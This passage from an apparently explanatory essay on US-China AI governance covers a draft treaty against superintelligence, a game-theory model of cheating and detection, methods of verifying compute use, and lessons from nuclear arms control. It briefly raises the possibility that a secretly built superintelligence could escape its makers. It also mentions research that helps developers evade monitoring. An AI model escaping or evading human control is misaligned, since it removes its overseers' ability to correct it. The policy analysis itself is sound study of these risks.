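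It is hard to see why Beijing would accept this. China would have to slow down while it was behind and without access to the chips it needed to catch up, whereas Amodei's company would be slowing down while ahead. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that China will not agree to any pacing deal that leaves it permanently second. They want Washington to be ready to threaten throttling to secure a mutual deal. The threat might persuade Beijing to negotiate, but it could also confirm the fear of permanent inferiority that makes a preventive attack more tempting.

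### A treaty against superintelligence

The most detailed alternative to small agreements is a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, which has long warned about superintelligence. They argue that governments should not accept even a 10% chance of human extinction, since governments tolerate only tiny risks of far smaller disasters, such as nuclear power accidents. The first serious loss of control could also be irreversible, in which case a channel for reporting it would come too late. Their treaty would stop progress towards superintelligence until researchers knew how to build it safely, which might take decades.

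The draft measures training in arithmetic operations and computing power in H100s, an Nvidia chip about as fast as the H200.

| Subject | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| **Training new models** | Banned above 10²⁴ operations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing |
| **Further training of existing models** | Banned above 10²³ operations |
| **Chips** | Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a monitored facility |
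| **Records** | Each country registers its clusters within 120 days, updates the register every 90 days and gives 14 days' notice before moving chips |
| **Research** | Banned if it would make general AI more capable or help developers evade monitoring |
| **Withdrawal** | 12 months' notice, during which the country must give up or disable its large clusters |

These limits are very strict. Moonshot used about four times the permitted number of operations to train Kimi K2 Thinking, and xAI used about 500 times the limit to train Grok 4. People could keep using existing models, but no company could train another like them.

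Scher and colleagues include the ban on research because better methods reduce the computing power needed to train a capable model. By one estimate they cite, the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year. A cluster of 16 H100s would need two years at full speed to perform 10²⁴ operations. After three years of progress at that rate, it could train an equally capable model in 27 days. Small clusters that inspectors aren't required to monitor would then be enough to defeat the treaty's purpose.

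The research ban would also be the hardest part to enforce, because a new training method can be written down in a notebook. Scher and colleagues rely on the small number of people who can do such research, probably thousands or tens of thousands. Officials could interview them and encourage them to report violations. American courts might not allow the ban. Lucero notes that recent Supreme Court decisions support treating computer code as protected speech.

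A council of the United States and China would run the system, and each country would have a veto. Unlike Glaser's grand bargain, the draft does not try to settle who should govern Taiwan, but it has to cover the island's chip factories. Taiwan would not sign the agreement but would declare itself bound by it, as it already does with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

If a country seemed to be building superintelligence anyway, the others could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, narrowly targeted airstrikes. A treaty meant to prevent a catastrophe could therefore lead to an attack on a nuclear power. Critics saw the same danger in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, though under the treaty inspectors would at least give governments better evidence before they acted. The withdrawal rule is nearly as difficult. A country that no longer felt safe in the treaty would have to disarm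 itself in AI before leaving, and Scher and colleagues concede that they know of no close precedent for this.

They also admit that neither government currently has the will to sign. They sketch a hypothetical path of six stages:

1. The presidents issue a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Both countries begin research on verification.
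2. AI and cybersecurity officials set up secure channels. Each country confidentially describes its most consequential AI systems every year and gives notice before large training runs.
3. The two countries negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them.
4. The treaty takes effect and other countries join.
5. Researchers use the time to solve the safety problems.
6. The world builds superintelligence safely.

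Washington and Beijing have completed parts of the first two stages, including the Lima statement on nuclear weapons and, at least on paper, the AI incident channel. Advance notice of large training runs would be a sensible next step. Like notice of a missile test, it would not restrict the activity itself, although companies would resist revealing their schedules. The third stage would be a much bigger change because the two governments would have to let each other forbid activities that they had previously only disclosed. Success in the first two stages would make such limits easier to discuss without making either government want them.

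### China's preference for global rules

On 23 October 2026, Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi called on China and the United States to "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Lucero had already noted China's emphasis on the United Nations, and China's 2024 Shanghai declaration on AI asserted every country's right to independent development. The Trump administration rejects global governance of AI, so the two governments disagree about both who should make the rules and what they should be.

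China has good reasons to prefer broad global rules made at the United Nations. Many developing countries share its dislike of American technology controls, so UN rules are less likely to single it out. Broad principles also require little of China. It did not endorse the last two international declarations on military AI, which suggests that it supports global rules in general more than specific ones.

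The superintelligence treaty would apply worldwide, but the United States and China would run it. That fits poorly with China's claim to speak for developing countries, though a veto over American training runs might appeal to Beijing. Other countries would eventually have to take part. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next country would catch up within a couple of years. As a practical compromise, Washington and Beijing could first agree on a standard form for reporting incidents or training runs, then invite other countries to use it.

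### Why larger limits need faster detection

A repeated game can show why a limit on training is much harder to sustain than an incident channel. In every round, each of two countries either keeps an agreement or cheats. If both keep it, each gets 3 points. A country that cheats while the other keeps the agreement gets 5, and if both cheat, each gets 1. A country that discovers cheating cheats in every later round.

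Suppose cheating goes unseen for k rounds. The cheater gains 2 points in each of those rounds, because it gets 5 instead of 3. It then loses 2 in every round afterwards, because it gets 1 instead of 3. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the discount factor, d, which is the value a country puts on a point in the next round compared with a point now. Of the total value of all the rounds, the share that comes after the first k is dᵏ. Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating if

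(5 − 3) × (1 − dᵏ) ≤ (3 − 1) × dᵏ,

which simplifies to dᵏ ≥ (5 − 3) ÷ (5 − 1) = 0.5. If cheating could win a decisive lead worth 50 points a round instead of 5, dᵏ would have to be at least 47 ÷ 49, or about 0.96. The table gives the smallest discount factor at which the agreement holds.

| | Cheating goes unseen for 1 round | Cheating goes unseen for 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheating pays 5** | 0.50 | 0.84 |
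| **Cheating pays 50** | 0.96 | 0.99 |

In the earlier example of a preventive attack, both countries had a discount factor of 0.9. With that discount factor, they would keep the first agreement even if cheating went undetected for six rounds, since 0.9⁶ is about 0.53. They would break the second agreement even if the other side always discovered cheating after one round.

Slow and imperfect detection is good enough for an incident channel, because a country gains little by hiding an accident. Under a treaty against superintelligence, punishing a cheater afterwards would not be enough, so the other country would have to stop the project before it succeeded. Scher and colleagues therefore propose gathering chips in places where inspectors can watch them and governments can disable them if necessary.

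Some of the model's omissions make an agreement look too easy. A country that won a decisive lead by cheating would not go back to getting 1 point when its rival found out. In practice, evidence of cheating is often ambiguous, so a false accusation could end an agreement that both sides were keeping. Companies might break the rules without their government's knowledge, and a president with two years left in office may care little about later rounds. The game also treats the two countries as equals, although the one that is behind may have more to gain from cheating.

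The 50 points also leave out the risk that the winner could not control what it builds, and this omission makes agreement look too hard. If leaders believed that a secret superintelligence would probably escape its makers, they would expect cheating to be a disaster for the cheater too, and it would take much less inspection to keep them honest. Scher and colleagues are counting on leaders to come to this view, but neither government has acted as though it holds it.

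### Ways of checking

To enforce a limit on training, inspectors would need to know where the chips are and what they are being used for. Finding them is the easier task. Scher and colleagues rate methods for doing so by the size of cluster each can detect.

| Method | What it detects | What it misses | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chip registries and sales records** | Who bought chips, down to clusters of about 100 H100s | Smuggled chips and false declarations | Could begin now, but existing chips need tracing |
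| **Satellite and aerial images** | Sites with 10,000 H100s or more | Most smaller sites, and what any site is computing | In use |
| **Energy monitoring** | Unusually high electricity use, at about 10,000 H100s or more | Smaller sites, or a data centre inside an aluminium smelter | Mostly available |
| **On-site inspection** | The number of chips and, with continuous access, how owners use them | Sites that nobody suspects | Possible now, if governments allow it |
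| **Interviews and whistleblowers** | Secret projects of any size | Projects whose staff stay silent | Possible now, but dangerous for the staff |
| **Hardware mechanisms** | A chip's location, and whether it is training a model | Older chips and successful tampering | Two to five years for a version that would resist a hostile government |

A hundred thousand H100s draw about 70 megawatts before cooling, which requires large power lines that satellites can see. A thousand draw 0.7 megawatts, no more than many ordinary factories, but running at full speed they could pass the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in 12 days. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, so a register of chips would be missing many from the start.

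The gap is less alarming if the aim is to stop anyone from training a dangerous model, rather than to prevent every breach of the limit. The same thousand chips would need about 16 years at full speed to repeat the training of Grok 4, whereas 100,000 would need about two months. The projects that matter most are therefore the easiest to find, as long as training methods don't improve much. If they do, the treaty will depend on its research ban, which is the hardest part for inspectors to check.

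Hardware mechanisms are the most ambitious method. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes attaching a second processor to each AI chip inside a tamper-resistant case. This processor could report how the owner was using the chip, or block forbidden uses. Existing security features would be inadequate because manufacturers designed them for commercial threats and often rushed them to market. Each government would also suspect the other of hiding a back door in the design. One remedy is to install two of these processors, one from each side, and shut the chip down if their outputs don't match.

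Inspectors would also have to check that the factory built the devices honestly. If they took apart one device in every 1,000, and someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, they would have a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of finding at least one of those. If someone had tampered with 3,000, the chance would be 95%. This sampling would help against a secret training project, which needs many chips, but it would be almost useless against a thief who wants to copy a model's weights, because one altered device may be enough.

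After engineers finish a secure design, countries will still have to install it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that this would take about four years with new chips, though they hope owners could adapt existing chips in one or two years. They also saw little progress on the technology in the year after experts made the two-to-five-year estimate.

Amodei calls placing outside evaluators inside AI companies the key step in verifying a slowdown. Evaluators can see things that satellites can't, such as unpublished experiments. But they would reassure Americans more than Chinese officials, who would have little reason to trust American evaluators' reports on an American company. To rely on such reports, Beijing would need Chinese evaluators inside American companies, and Washington would want the same access in China.

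### Nuclear arms control as a guide

Most plans for an AI treaty borrow from nuclear arms control. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so and concludes that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because it can show which nuclear policies would fail for AI.

The history of nuclear arms control is a good guide to what rivals will consider fair. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Hatz contrasts this failure with the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which became possible once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. Beijing could easily see a slowdown combined with chip controls as another Baruch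 Plan. An agreement to keep dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists has better prospects, since both countries are vulnerable to such groups.

The comparison with nuclear arms control is most misleading about measurement. Nuclear inspectors could use neutron detectors to tell the SS-20 missile, which Moscow had agreed to give up, from the similar-looking SS-25, which it could keep. As *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out, no instrument can do the same for a dangerous AI model, and experts don't yet agree on what would count as proof. Chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, so nuclear methods carry over much better to limits on hardware than to limits on what a model can do.

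Small violations also mattered less in nuclear arms control. The 1991 START treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union 6,000 deployed warheads each. If one had hidden another 50, the other could still have retaliated and destroyed it. A single hidden AI project might change the balance if a takeoff is possible, so inspectors would have to meet a much higher standard. They would also be dealing with private companies and a technology that can change several times during one negotiation.

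Biological weapons may be a closer parallel, because a small laboratory can do legitimate and forbidden work with the same equipment. The 1972 convention banning them had no inspections, and the Soviet Union joined it but secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

Arms control also shows that verification takes years to develop. In 1974 Washington and Moscow agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but American doubts about measuring the explosions helped delay ratification until 1990. In 1988, scientists from each country measured an explosion at the other's test site in the Joint Verification Experiment. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* cites the experiment as a model and calls for many more teams to build and test verification systems for AI. The Institute for Progress (IFP) in Washington recommends using the AI Dialogue to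 prepare verification measures and write joint guidelines for rapid gains in AI's abilities.

This preparation is worth doing even if the superintelligence treaty is a bad idea. Small agreements are the right ones to make now, because the two governments can keep them without much trust. But small agreements won't slow a race to superintelligence, and if leaders later decide they must slow it, they won't have 16 years to work out how to check each other's compliance. American and Chinese engineers could begin with their own experiment in a third country. One team would run a mix of permitted and forbidden jobs on a few hundred chips, and the other would try to tell which were which.
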